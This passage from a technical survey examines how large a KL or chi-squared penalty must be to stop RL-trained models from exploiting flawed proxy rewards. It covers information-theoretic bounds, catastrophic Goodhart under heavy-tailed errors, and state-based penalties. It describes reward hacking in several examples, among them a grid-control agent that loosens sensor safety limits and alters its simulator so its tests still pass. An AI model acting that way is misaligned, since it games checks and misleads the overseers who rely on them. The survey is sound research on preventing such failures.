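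Generalization may also explain the threshold near 2,000 comparisons. If gains were proportional to √(log M), a reward model trained on 2,000 comparisons would achieve 82% of the gain of one trained on 90,000. But Gao and colleagues found that reward models learned almost nothing from so few. Their result is consistent with the theorem, which gives only an upper limit on the gain, but it shows that a developer with little data can be far below that limit.

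Which answers people compare also matters. According to *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), collecting comparisons on answers closer to those the trained policy writes can reduce the reward model's errors on the policy's answers, in addition to the reduction that comes from having more data. The paper derives no rule for the number of labels, but if two datasets have the same M and one covers the policy's answers better, there is a good case for allowing a larger departure with that one.

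### When no practical amount of data is enough

Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that knows how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The reward is consequentialist, meaning it depends only on the outcome and not on the actions that led to it. The designers specify it once, before the agent acts.

The researchers compare two robots that have no information about what their designers want. The first is controlled by an untrained network and will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is superintelligent and maximizes a random function of its camera images, so it might rearrange the world to produce images that score highly. The researchers assume that the second robot does much worse by the designers' standards, and they call performance catastrophic if the expected true reward falls below a threshold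 between the two robots' rewards.

The theorem gives a lower bound on how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain for an unrestrained agent to stay above the threshold. It assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that the outcomes an agent can bring about are no better or worse than others.

A simplified case shows how the bound works. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, and the agent can bring about any particular outcome with a probability of one in a billion. Suppose also that the outcomes are divided at random into a billion groups, and the environment makes only one group attainable. The designers don't know which, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in a large share of the groups. For the agent to reach a safe outcome at least half the time, the proxy needs an average of about 4 bits of information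 per group, which is the KL divergence between a 50% chance of safety and a 0.1% chance. That comes to about 4 billion bits, and each comparison provides at most one bit, so the designers would need at least about 4 billion comparisons.

Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be far larger for a real agent. They imagine a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages happen because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the sensors' safety limits, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designers could forbid both tricks, but there are too many others to list in advance. Describing one full course of events might take terabytes of data, and the designers would need to describe perhaps millions or billions of them.

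That estimate seems too pessimistic. The theorem counts the bits needed to point to some safe outcome, not to describe it in full. If one outcome in a million is safe, pointing to a safe one takes about 20 bits, however long its description. Terabytes would be needed only if safe outcomes were extraordinarily rare.

The assumption that no outcome is reliably attainable is also doubtful. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same reward, and argue that the requirement stays just as large if everything in a group tends to be attainable or unattainable together. But an agent can almost always reach some outcome in which the grid runs much as it does now by doing nothing. If the group of such outcomes is attainable with near certainty, the bound in the simplified case falls from 4 billion bits to about 4. Four bits might still not make the agent safe,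 but the theorem would no longer give a reason to expect a catastrophe.

### Holding the agent back by the right amount

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a poor proxy can be useful if the agent doesn't pursue it too hard. Their reference policy chooses at random among the best policies available to someone with no information. The agent maximizes proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from this reference policy. However little information the designers can convey, some proxy within that limit, combined with some value of β, lets the agent do better than the reference policy. This requires only that the policies the reference policy chooses among sometimes differ in true reward.

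The proof concerns the case where β is very large. The penalized optimum multiplies each policy's probability by exp(proxy reward/β), so the gain in true reward is approximately 1/β times the covariance between proxy and true reward under the reference policy. If the proxy is a small multiple η of the true reward plus independent noise, the average covariance is η times the variance of the true reward. This is positive for any η above zero, so a small first step away from the reference policy increases true reward on average.

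The researchers call this result Goldilocks' Law and conclude that limiting capabilities by the right amount yields valuable outcomes. The theorem supports only the weaker claim that some improvement on the starting point is possible. It does not show that the improvement is large, and it gives no formula for the best β. It also applies to a proxy that the researchers chose, whose noise is unrelated to the true reward. In the earlier example with two answers, the covariance was negative, so even the smallest movement made the model worse.

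Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that restraint limits how useful an AI can be. They suggest letting the agent keep learning what people want while it acts, so designers don't have to specify everything at the start. The bound on information doesn't cover an agent whose objective changes in this way.

### Knowledge of the objective and the size of the reward

In both theories, the case for restraint depends on how much the designers have conveyed about what they want, not on how large the rewards are. In the formula of Aouad and colleagues, σ multiplies the gain but doesn't affect the largest KL budget the data can support. If every reward were ten times as large, that budget would stay the same and the matching β would grow tenfold. Marklund and colleagues assume that true reward lies in a fixed range, so their bound depends only on information and attainability.

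For a power penalty, this would mean allowing an agent more power when designers have better evidence about its task reward, not simply when that reward is higher. Neither theory measures power, though. The log M rule counts the nats needed to pick out an answer, and picking out a very dangerous plan could take no more nats than picking out a harmless one.

The theories differ most on what happens when an AI tries something nobody has evaluated. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, such a response is on average as good as the reference policy's, so permitting too much departure mostly just brings no extra benefit. Marklund and colleagues treat a typical unexamined outcome as far worse than leaving things alone, so in their theory too little restraint leads to catastrophe. Designers who want a power penalty are worried about catastrophic outcomes, which gives them reason to set the limit well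 below the point where more freedom stops helping.

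## The view that no KL coefficient is enough when reward errors are heavy-tailed

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso dispute the assumption, shared by most of the arguments so far, that some value of the KL coefficient β is about right and the difficulty is finding it. They prove that when the errors in a proxy reward are heavy-tailed, a policy can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy, yet be no better than the reference policy by the true reward. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. No value of β rules it out, and neither does a cap on the KL divergence. But they found no clear sign of heavy tails in the two reward models they examined.

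### A large reward for a tiny divergence

In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rare more slowly than in any exponential distribution. If the proxy reward U is heavy-tailed, then for any a > 0, the probability S(t) that the reference policy gives an answer with U above t is larger than exp(−at) once t is large enough.

The proof constructs a policy that exploits this. It subtracts a constant from U so that U averages zero under the reference policy, then chooses a high threshold t and a number c smaller than t. The new policy assigns a total probability of c/t to answers above the threshold. Answers above the threshold keep their probabilities relative to each other, as do answers below it.

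This moves a probability of c/t − S(t) from below the threshold to above it. Answers above the threshold earn more than t on average, and those below it earn less than zero, so the average reward rises by more than

t · ( c/t − S(t) ) = c − t · S(t).

If the average reward is finite, t · S(t) goes to zero as t grows, so the gain ends up at least about c.

The new policy multiplies the probability of every answer in a group by the same factor, so its KL divergence from the reference policy has only two terms:

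KL = (c/t) · log( (c/t) / S(t) ) + (1 − c/t) · log( (1 − c/t) / (1 − S(t)) ).

The second term is negative, because answers below the threshold have become less common. In the first term, c/t is less than 1, so the whole divergence is less than (c/t) · log(1/S(t)). With a heavy tail, log(1/S(t)) is less than a·t for any positive a once t is large enough, so the divergence is less than a·c. Since a can be as small as we like, the divergence goes to zero as t grows, while the gain stays at about c or more.

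The table gives the divergence for c = 10, so each policy gains about 10 points of reward or more.

| Chance of a reward above t | KL divergence at t = 1,000 | KL divergence at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| t⁻³ (heavy-tailed) | 0.15 nats | 0.0003 nats |
| exp(−t) (exponential) | 9.9 nats | 10 nats |
| Standard normal | 5,000 nats | 5,000,000 nats |

In the first row, at t = 1,000, the policy gives an extreme answer 1% of the time, while the reference policy does so one time in a billion. This 10-million-fold increase contributes 16 nats per extreme answer, but only 1% of answers are extreme. At t = 1,000,000, each extreme answer contributes 30 nats, but only one answer in 100,000 is extreme. With an exponential tail, each extreme answer contributes about 1,000 nats at the lower threshold and a million at the higher one, so needing fewer of them at the higher threshold doesn't reduce the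 total. Under that exponential tail, gaining 10 points by any method takes at least 7.6 nats.

A larger c gives a larger gain, and the divergence still falls to zero. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with a Student's t distribution, whose tail also falls as t⁻³. They raise the probability of rewards above t to t^(−0.8), which exceeds c/t for large t. As t grows, the average reward increases without limit while the divergence falls to zero.

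This argument concerns the distribution of rewards, but a language model can only choose the probability of each next token. A second theorem shows that the argument still holds. Each step only adds the chosen token to the text, and the reward depends only on the finished answer, so any reweighting of whole answers corresponds to some set of token probabilities. The theorem doesn't cover agents whose actions have uncertain results, because they can't reweight outcomes so freely.

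### Why a larger β doesn't help

The formula for the best penalized policy leads to the same conclusion. The highest possible value of the penalized objective is β · log Z, which is equal to

β · log E[ exp(U/β) ],

where the average is over the reference policy's answers. If U has a heavy upper tail, this average is infinite for every β, because exp(t/β) eventually grows faster than S(t) shrinks. The objective then has no upper limit and there is no best policy. The construction above shows how a policy can reach any value: it gains about c and pays β times a divergence that goes to zero.

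With the exponential tail exp(−t), the highest value is infinite when β is 1 or below. When β is above 1, it is β · log(β/(β − 1)), which is about 1.4 at β = 2 and 2.6 at β = 1.1. With a normal distribution, the highest value is finite for every positive β.

So a developer could keep the objective finite by choosing a large enough β if the tail were exponential, but not if it were heavy. A KL budget has the same weakness, because any cap above zero allows an unlimited proxy reward when the tail is heavy.

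### What happens to the true reward

A tiny divergence does limit how much the true reward can change if the true reward is light-tailed. If its tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, the earlier limit of σ · √(2·KL) applies. For somewhat heavier tails, such as exponential ones, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) adds a term proportional to the KL divergence to that limit.

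At 0.0003 nats, the average true reward can therefore rise or fall by only about 0.02 standard deviations, while the proxy reward increases by 10 points or more.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, in which optimizing a measure too hard is useless for the real goal, from a strong one, in which it is harmful. Despite its name, catastrophic Goodhart is the weak kind. But if the true reward had a heavy lower tail, meaning that disasters grow in size faster than they grow rare, the same construction could produce a policy with a tiny KL divergence and an arbitrarily bad average outcome.

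The outlook is better when errors are light-tailed. Suppose the proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. Kwa and colleagues state that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the true reward of the best penalized policy grows without limit as β falls to zero. Their printed proof is a few lines long, and one step assumes that half of the limit the proof is meant to establish is infinite.

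A different argument does work. The best penalized policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). If V and X are independent, the second factor favors good and bad answers equally and cancels out of the average true reward, which is

E[ V · exp(V/β) ] / E[ exp(V/β) ].

Training on the true reward with the same β would give exactly this result. As β falls, the average puts more weight on the highest values of V, so it rises without limit. For example, if V and X are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, at β = 0.5 the true reward rises by 2 and the proxy reward by 4, at a divergence of 4 nats.

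These averages have to be finite for every β, so both tails must be lighter than any exponential. The paper's definition also counts an exponential tail as light, but with such a tail there is no best policy once β is small enough, so the theorem as stated fails.

The difference between heavy and light tails also matters without a KL penalty. Suppose an agent chooses at random among all answers whose proxy reward is above a threshold. If the errors are independent of the true reward and have much heavier tails, a very high proxy reward nearly always comes from a huge error in scoring an ordinary answer. As the threshold rises, the average true reward returns to its starting level. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, the average true reward rises without limit.

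Kwa and colleagues checked these predictions by simulating best-of-n sampling with n up to 65,536. They gave the true reward a standard deviation of 2 and most of the errors a standard deviation of 1. With normal errors, true reward kept rising as n grew. In five of the six combinations with lognormal or Student's t errors, true reward peaked at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000, a KL divergence of about 4 to 6 nats, and then fell. In the sixth it peaked much later. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose variance is infinite, true reward never rose noticeably.

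### When errors depend on quality

The positive results for light tails assume that reward error is independent of true reward, which is probably false for real reward models. Gao and colleagues found that true reward fell, even though these measurements suggest that reward models are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues attribute the fall to dependence between error and true reward, since the features that lead a proxy to overrate an answer may also make the answer worse.

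Errors that average zero at every level of quality can still stop true reward from improving. Suppose true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Answers with a true reward between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the reward model scores all other answers perfectly. Very high scores then nearly always belong to mediocre answers, because only they have errors. As the score threshold rises, the average true reward of the answers above it goes to 1, because the better mediocre answers need a smaller error to reach a given score. The paper incorrectly says that this average goes to 0. Either way, true reward stops improving, although every distribution is light-tailed.

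When the error depends on the goal, a lighter tail can be worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case with heavy-tailed errors in which selecting for a higher score drives the goal toward zero, its lowest possible value. The lighter the error's tail, the faster this happens.

It also matters whether the true reward is heavy-tailed. A commenter on *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty*, an earlier blog post about these results, objects that true reward may have tails about as heavy as the error's. An extreme score could then reflect an excellent outcome. The commenter also argues that almost nothing can be predicted without assuming independence. That is too strong, because the theorem about proxy reward doesn't assume independence, but it is a fair point about true reward.

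### Whether reward models have heavy tails

Observing the errors directly would require knowing the true reward, so Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the proxy reward instead. They regard a light-tailed proxy reward as strong evidence of light-tailed errors, because heavy-tailed errors could produce one only if heavy tails in the true reward cancelled them out.

They tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha.

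| Reward model | Texts scored | Distribution of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens | Close to normal |
| Starling 7B | 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens | Ambiguous, with heavier tails than a normal distribution |
| Starling 7B | 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens by Llama 2 7B-chat | Close to normal, with a longer tail of low rewards |

They plotted the rewards against normal and exponential distributions and used the Hill estimator, which measures how far the largest values lie above a cutoff. For a heavy-tailed distribution, it estimates the tail index, which is 1/3 for a tail that falls as t⁻³, and the estimate should stabilize as the cutoff moves. The estimate didn't stabilize for the texts written by Llama. For Starling's scores of random tokens, it was about 0.20 at high cutoffs but fluctuated at lower ones. The Llama texts are the most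 relevant of the three samples because a real reference policy writes sentences, not random tokens.

A sample of 16,000 texts is unlikely to include an answer with a probability of one in a billion, the kind that the policy in the first table exploits. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for high-scoring token sequences, using an optimization method designed to find inputs that make language models misbehave. The best sequence found in 1,000 iterations had a Starling reward of 2.24, and the natural logarithm of its probability under Llama was about −1,340.

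Suppose a policy gave this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama. Its KL divergence from Llama would be 0.01 · (1,339.70 + log 0.01) = 13.35 nats, and its average reward would be only about 0.026 higher. (The paper gives this gain as 0.01 · (2.2377 − 0.3329), which is 0.019, but its stated answer of 0.0257 is right if Llama's average reward is −0.3329.) A policy with the same KL divergence could give only answers from the top 1 in 630,000 of Llama's output, which would gain far more reward.

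So this particular sequence is too improbable to be a useful exploit. But the calculation may overstate the divergence needed. If many other sequences earn similar rewards, a policy could spread its 1% over all of them, and the divergence would depend on their total probability. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, as the paper acknowledges.

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, points out that these measurements lack some standard checks. Kwa and colleagues didn't fit a generalized Pareto distribution, the usual model for values above a high threshold, or test whether its tail index stayed stable when the threshold changed. Zhou applied such checks to toxicity scores for text from language models. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's input seemed to raise the tail index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts,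 the difference was 0.009.

Toxicity scores also appeared very heavy-tailed, with indices of 0.9 to 1.2, even though scores bounded between 0 and 1 can't have heavy tails. When Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, the indices were between −0.18 and 0, which indicates light tails. These scores aren't rewards, but they show how easily a tail measurement can go wrong.

The standard error Zhou uses for the tail index is about (1 + index)/√n, where n is the number of values above the threshold. The top 5% of 16,000 texts is 800 values, which gives an index of 1/3 a standard error of about 0.05. A sample of that size could therefore reveal a t⁻³ tail that began within the top 5% of rewards, but could easily miss one that began much further out.

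Later papers also mostly find or assume light tails. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) describes 5,000 rewards for each of two partial solutions to a mathematics problem. Their upper tails were close to that of a truncated normal distribution, but two partial solutions are little evidence for a general claim. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) models rewards as a mixture of normal distributions and reports evidence that this is reasonable.

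Hsu, Lei and Chen (*Best-of-Tails*, 2026) estimate how heavy the reward tail is for each prompt and argue for more cautious selection when it is heavy. But they first scale rewards between 0 and 1, and by "heavy" they mean that many answers score near the maximum. That is almost the opposite of a few answers having enormous scores, so their results don't show whether the conditions for catastrophic Goodhart hold.

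### Whether training would find the exploit

The theorem shows that certain policies exist, but it doesn't show that training reaches them. Kwa and colleagues say the result depends on how training proceeds. They think it more likely that, under a fixed β, the proxy reward and the KL divergence will both grow without limit, which could still allow true reward to rise.

Rare answers are also hard to discover. If the reference policy gives extreme answers one time in a billion, a training run that samples a million answers has about a 0.1% chance of producing one, unless training has already made them more likely. Training can find an extreme answer more easily if a series of small changes leads to it and each change earns a little more reward.

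Kwa and colleagues created such a path in an experiment with PPO. They treated a reward model's score as the true reward and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. They trained the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the sum, with an adaptive controller aiming for a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text but used "the" more often than usual. Later its answers repeated "the" a very large number of times, and the proxy reward passed a billion.

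The experiment shows that a KL target doesn't reliably prevent this kind of failure, but it isn't a clean test of the theorem. The exploit in the theorem is so rare that the divergence stays tiny, whereas text full of "the" departs far from normal writing. The controller may also just have been too slow. If it could raise β by at most 2% per update, like the one Ziegler and colleagues used, it would have needed more than 1,000 updates to raise β a billionfold. The researchers also note that other settings, such as clipping the reward, would have prevented the failure.

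They have a separate reason to expect a KL target to fail even if the controller works perfectly. They imagine a model that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme each exploit is. More extreme exploits increase the divergence, so to stay at the target the model has to exploit less often or give worse ordinary answers. Once the proxy reward is large, giving worse ordinary answers reduces it much less than exploiting less often would.

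Suppose the KL target is 0.5 nats and the tail falls as t⁻³. If the model uses the whole budget on exploits with proxy rewards above a million, they can make up about 1.4% of its answers, which gives an average proxy reward of at least 13,800. Using 0.1 nats to improve its ordinary answers instead could raise their true reward by at most about 0.45 standard deviations, but would reduce the average proxy reward from exploits by at least 2,700. A model that maximizes proxy reward at this target would therefore use nearly the whole budget on exploits, and its true reward would stay close to the reference policy's.

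Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested the KL penalty with artificially heavy-tailed rewards. They say that open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they raised the size of each reward to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. This preserves the ranking of answers but greatly exaggerates the best and worst. For example, the eighth power turns a reward of 2 into 256 and 0.5 into about 0.004.

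They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with β = 1 and judged it with a stronger reward model. As the model moved away from the reference policy, the exaggerated proxy reward generally kept rising, while the score from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Adding heavy-tailed random noise to the reward produced a similar pattern.

In another of their experiments, the heavy tail came from the exploit. They trained a language model against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, using an attack that feeds the reward model raw token numbers without the prompt, so nonsense can earn very high scores. With the KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. The score from the attacked reward model kept rising, while the score from a second reward model rose and then fell.

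This suggests that light tails on ordinary text don't guarantee light tails once a model starts exploiting its reward. But Zhang and colleagues measured the tail under the policy in training, whereas the theorem is about the tail under the reference policy. They also used only β = 1 in these comparisons, so the results don't show that a larger KL coefficient would have failed. They propose replacing the KL divergence with a measure that penalizes rare, extreme departures more heavily.

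### Bounding the reward

A bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. Strictly, every language model's reward is bounded, because a model with a limited output length can produce only a finite number of answers. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

When the reward has a maximum, some β is always large enough, but it may be too large to be useful. As in the earlier two-answer example, a group of flawed answers makes up more than half of the output once β falls below about their extra reward divided by the logarithm of the odds against them. If the tail falls as t⁻³ up to the maximum, this threshold for answers that reach the maximum is about 48 when the maximum is 1,000 and about 24,000 when it is a million. With an exponential tail, the threshold is about 1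 in both cases.

A heavy tail therefore requires β to grow almost in proportion to the largest possible error, which designers usually don't know. A β that large also prevents useful learning. If the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the errors are independent of it, the best policy improves true reward by 1/β, which is about 0.02 at β = 48.

Developers can lower the maximum by clipping the reward, so that all scores above a certain level count the same. If every reward is between −1 and 1, the limit of σ · √(2·KL) applies with σ = 1, so the average reward can change by only about 0.02 at 0.0003 nats. Researchers who train agents to play Atari games often clip each change in score to this range. The clipping has to apply to each answer's reward separately. If developers instead apply a bounded function to the average reward, extra proxy reward soon stops mattering,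 and the model does best by lowering its KL divergence to almost zero while keeping a rare, extreme exploit.

Clipping can also make the reward wrong. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a few very large gains and losses matter a lot. An agent with a clipped reward would have no reason to distinguish a ruinous loss from any other loss beyond the limit.

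They expect heavy-tailed errors to become more likely as developers train AI on other kinds of reward, because many real-world quantities are heavy-tailed. Their measurements of chat reward models are therefore weak evidence about an agent whose task is to earn money or acquire resources, the sort of agent a power penalty would be meant to restrain.

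## The view that the penalty should measure something else

The arguments so far have mostly assumed that the penalty should measure KL divergence from a reference policy, and asked how large it should be. Two groups argue that the choice of what to measure matters more than the coefficient. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose replacing KL divergence with chi-squared divergence and comparing the states an agent reaches as well as the actions it takes. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that staying close to a reference policy gives little protection if that policy only imitates the people designers trust.

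### A correlation that breaks under optimization

In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, self-driving cars merge onto a highway among human drivers. The designers want short commutes but reward high average speed, which normally goes with short commutes. A car trained only on average speed stops on the on-ramp and stays there. Traffic on the highway then flows freely, but the cars stuck behind it on the ramp never arrive.

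Laidlaw and colleagues define a correlated proxy as one whose correlation with the true reward, ρ, is positive over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The definition excludes rewards that were bad guides from the start, such as the one in the earlier two-answer example, where ρ was −1.

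If both rewards are measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ).

Chi-squared divergence (χ²) and KL divergence both use the ratio of the trained policy's probability for an output to the reference policy's. χ² is the average of this ratio over the trained policy's outputs, minus 1. KL divergence is the average of the ratio's logarithm. If the trained policy always gives an answer that the reference policy gave 1% of the time, the KL divergence is 4.6 nats and χ² is 99.

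The proof uses the difference between the proxy reward and ρ times the true reward. Under the reference policy, this difference has mean zero and variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching to another policy can raise its mean by at most √((1 − ρ²) · χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from an increase in the true reward.

The bound leads to a new objective, which is to maximize the proxy reward minus κ · √χ², and to a formula for the coefficient:

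κ = σ · √(1 − ρ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. The formula gives 0.87σ for a correlation of 0.5, 0.44σ for 0.9 and 0.14σ for 0.99.

Designers still have to estimate ρ, which depends on a true reward they can't compute. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the proxy's mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, ρ is at least 1 − ε. Designers could estimate that error from trustworthy ratings of a sample of the reference policy's behavior. If it were 20% of the variance, ρ would be at least 0.8, so κ = 0.6σ would be enough.

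They can't avoid the estimate by choosing a κ that is safe for every positive correlation. That κ is σ, and because the proxy gain can never exceed σ · √χ², no policy would score better than the reference policy. Even with the right κ, the theorem may guarantee only that training does no harm. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy beats the reference policy on both rewards, yet the bound never rises above zero.

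### Chi-squared divergence and heavy tails

The two penalties treat very high rewards differently. Consider a language model answering one prompt. At the optimum, shifting a little probability between two answers that the model uses can't improve the objective, so the reward minus the marginal penalty must be equal for both. For the penalty κ · √χ², this gives

q(y)/p₀(y) = (√χ² / κ) · max( 0, r(y) − threshold ).

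An answer's probability therefore grows in a straight line with its reward, whereas a KL penalty multiplies it by exp(r/β).

Suppose proxy rewards are normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and κ is 0.58, the formula's value for a correlation of 0.81. The threshold is then 0, so the best policy under the chi-squared penalty drops every below-average answer and multiplies the probability of each other answer by 2.5 times its reward. Now add a flawed answer with a reward of 20 that the reference policy gives one time in a billion. Under the chi-squared penalty, it becomes 50 times as likely, or one in 20 million. With a KL penalty at β = 1, it makes up 23% of the output, even though the gain from ordinary answers is smaller than under the chi-squared penalty (1.0 against 1.25).

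Laidlaw and colleagues don't discuss heavy tails, but their inequality settles part of the question. The proxy gain is at most σ · √χ² for any distribution with a finite variance. A policy therefore can't get a large gain from a tiny chi-squared divergence, as the construction in *Catastrophic Goodhart* does with a tiny KL divergence. If that construction raises the total probability of answers above a threshold t from S to p, its chi-squared divergence is

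χ² = (p − S)² / ( S · (1 − S) ).

The table takes p = 10/t, for a gain of about 10 points.

| Chance of a reward above t | χ² at t = 1,000 | χ² at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| t⁻³ (finite variance) | 100,000 | 100,000,000 |
| t^(−1.5) (infinite variance) | 3.1 | 0.1 |

In the first row, the chi-squared (χ²) divergence grows a thousandfold as the threshold rises, whereas the KL divergence shrinks. In the second row, χ² also shrinks toward zero, so the exploit works again. χ² therefore resists heavy tails as long as the variance is finite.

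Designers may not be able to tell whether the variance is finite. If the tail falls as t^(−2.1), it is finite, but about 63% of the average squared reward comes from rewards so high that fewer than one text in 16,000 reaches them. An estimate of σ from 16,000 texts would therefore usually be much too small, and κ would be too small as well.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, arrive at chi-squared divergence by a different argument. They ask how much preference data a developer needs to find a policy as good as some target policy. The amount depends on the target's coverage coefficient, which equals 1 + χ² and measures how poorly the reference policy's answers cover the target's. If the reference policy gives N answers with equal probability and the target always gives the same one of them, the coverage coefficient is N and the KL divergence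 is log N. A chi-squared budget could therefore grow in proportion to the amount of data, which fits Aouad and colleagues' finding that a KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of that amount.

Huang and colleagues prove that KL regularization is too weak to prevent a model from overfitting to limited data. They change one line of direct preference optimization so that it penalizes a mixture of chi-squared and KL divergence. They prove that the resulting policy performs nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well and is never much worse than the reference policy. Developers still have to choose a coefficient for the mixture.

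### Penalizing actions or states

A penalty on action probabilities can stay small even when small changes in behavior add up to a very different outcome. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps in a room with a one-way door. At each step in the room, the reference policy has a 0.01% chance of going through the door, and the trained policy has a 0.3% chance. The two policies act alike more than 99% of the time, and the KL divergence between their actions averages 0.002 nats per step. But the reference policy ends up outside in 9.5% of episodes and the trained policy in 95%.

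Something similar happened in Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation of a diabetes patient, where the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy took similar actions, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

They therefore penalize differences in the occupancy measure, which is the share of time an agent spends in each state (or each combination of state and action), with later steps counting for less. They also prove that no penalty on the average divergence between action probabilities can guarantee against reward hacking. In their counterexample, the agent starts in a good state and at each step has a small chance of moving permanently to a bad one. Doubling that chance barely changes the agent's actions but makes it spend much more time in the bad state.

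The proof relies on averaging over steps. If designers add up the KL divergence instead, the total can't be smaller than the KL divergence between the states the two policies reach. In the one-way door example, the total is 2.3 nats, which is no longer negligible. But the total is roughly the average multiplied by the number of steps, so summing is much like averaging with a larger coefficient. A large coefficient also penalizes harmless differences in how the agent acts.

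The two penalties are the same for a chatbot that answers a single prompt. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each text, so two models that produce different texts must have chosen different tokens. The penalties differ when a model uses tools or holds a long conversation, because its environment then affects what happens next.

### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in the traffic and insulin simulations and three other environments. In a pandemic simulation, the agent sets lockdown rules and the proxy leaves out the political damage they do. In a gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes but also earns proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. The last environment is RLHF with a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model and an 8-billion-parameter gold model.

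They trained with five random seeds for each combination of penalty and coefficient. The table gives the median true reward at the best coefficient. For penalties on states, it uses the better of two versions, one comparing states alone and the other comparing states together with actions.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, states | χ², states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
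| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.6 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 7.62 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | (same as actions) | (same as actions) |

Penalizing states instead of actions made a larger difference than switching from KL to chi-squared divergence. In the pandemic and insulin simulations, a penalty on actions could prevent reward hacking but allowed almost no improvement on the reference policy. Switching to chi-squared helped less consistently. KL did better in the pandemic simulation, and did slightly better in three of the five environments when the penalty applied to actions. Chi-squared had its clearest advantage in the tomato gridworld, though the paper's summary table understates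 KL there, listing its best result as 7.07 when the full results include 7.62.

Comparing the penalties at their best coefficients is generous, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to find those coefficients. Designers who don't have the true reward need a penalty that works over a wide range of coefficients. In RLHF, of nine coefficients between 0.00008 and 0.8, training with the chi-squared penalty beat the reference policy at five, from 0.0008 to 0.08, while training with the KL penalty beat it only at 0.025 and 0.08. At 0.008, the median reward with KL dropped to 12.73. Results with chi-squared also varied less between seeds. When GPT-4o-mini compared the best models' answers with the reference policy's, the chi-squared models won between 52% and 54% of the time, while the KL models won between 12% and 54% because one seed had exploited the proxy.

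In the other environments, chi-squared had less of an advantage. In the pandemic environment, penalizing KL divergence between states beat the reference policy at every coefficient from 0.012 to 1.2, a hundredfold range. In the insulin simulation, both divergences worked over about a fivefold range of coefficients when computed over states and actions together.

In the traffic simulation, too weak a penalty was also much worse than too strong a penalty. With a chi-squared penalty over states and actions, a coefficient five times the best value lowered the median reward from −1,150 to −1,850, which was still better than the reference policy. A coefficient a quarter of the best value lowered it to −54,000.

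The formula for κ was only a rough guide. In the traffic, insulin and tomato environments, the best coefficient was about 0.2σ, which the formula would give only for a correlation of 0.98. At κ = σ, the exact optimum is the reference policy itself, so the penalty should in theory keep agents at that safe baseline. But in the insulin simulation, agents trained at that strength scored −113 thousand, far below the reference policy's −73 thousand.

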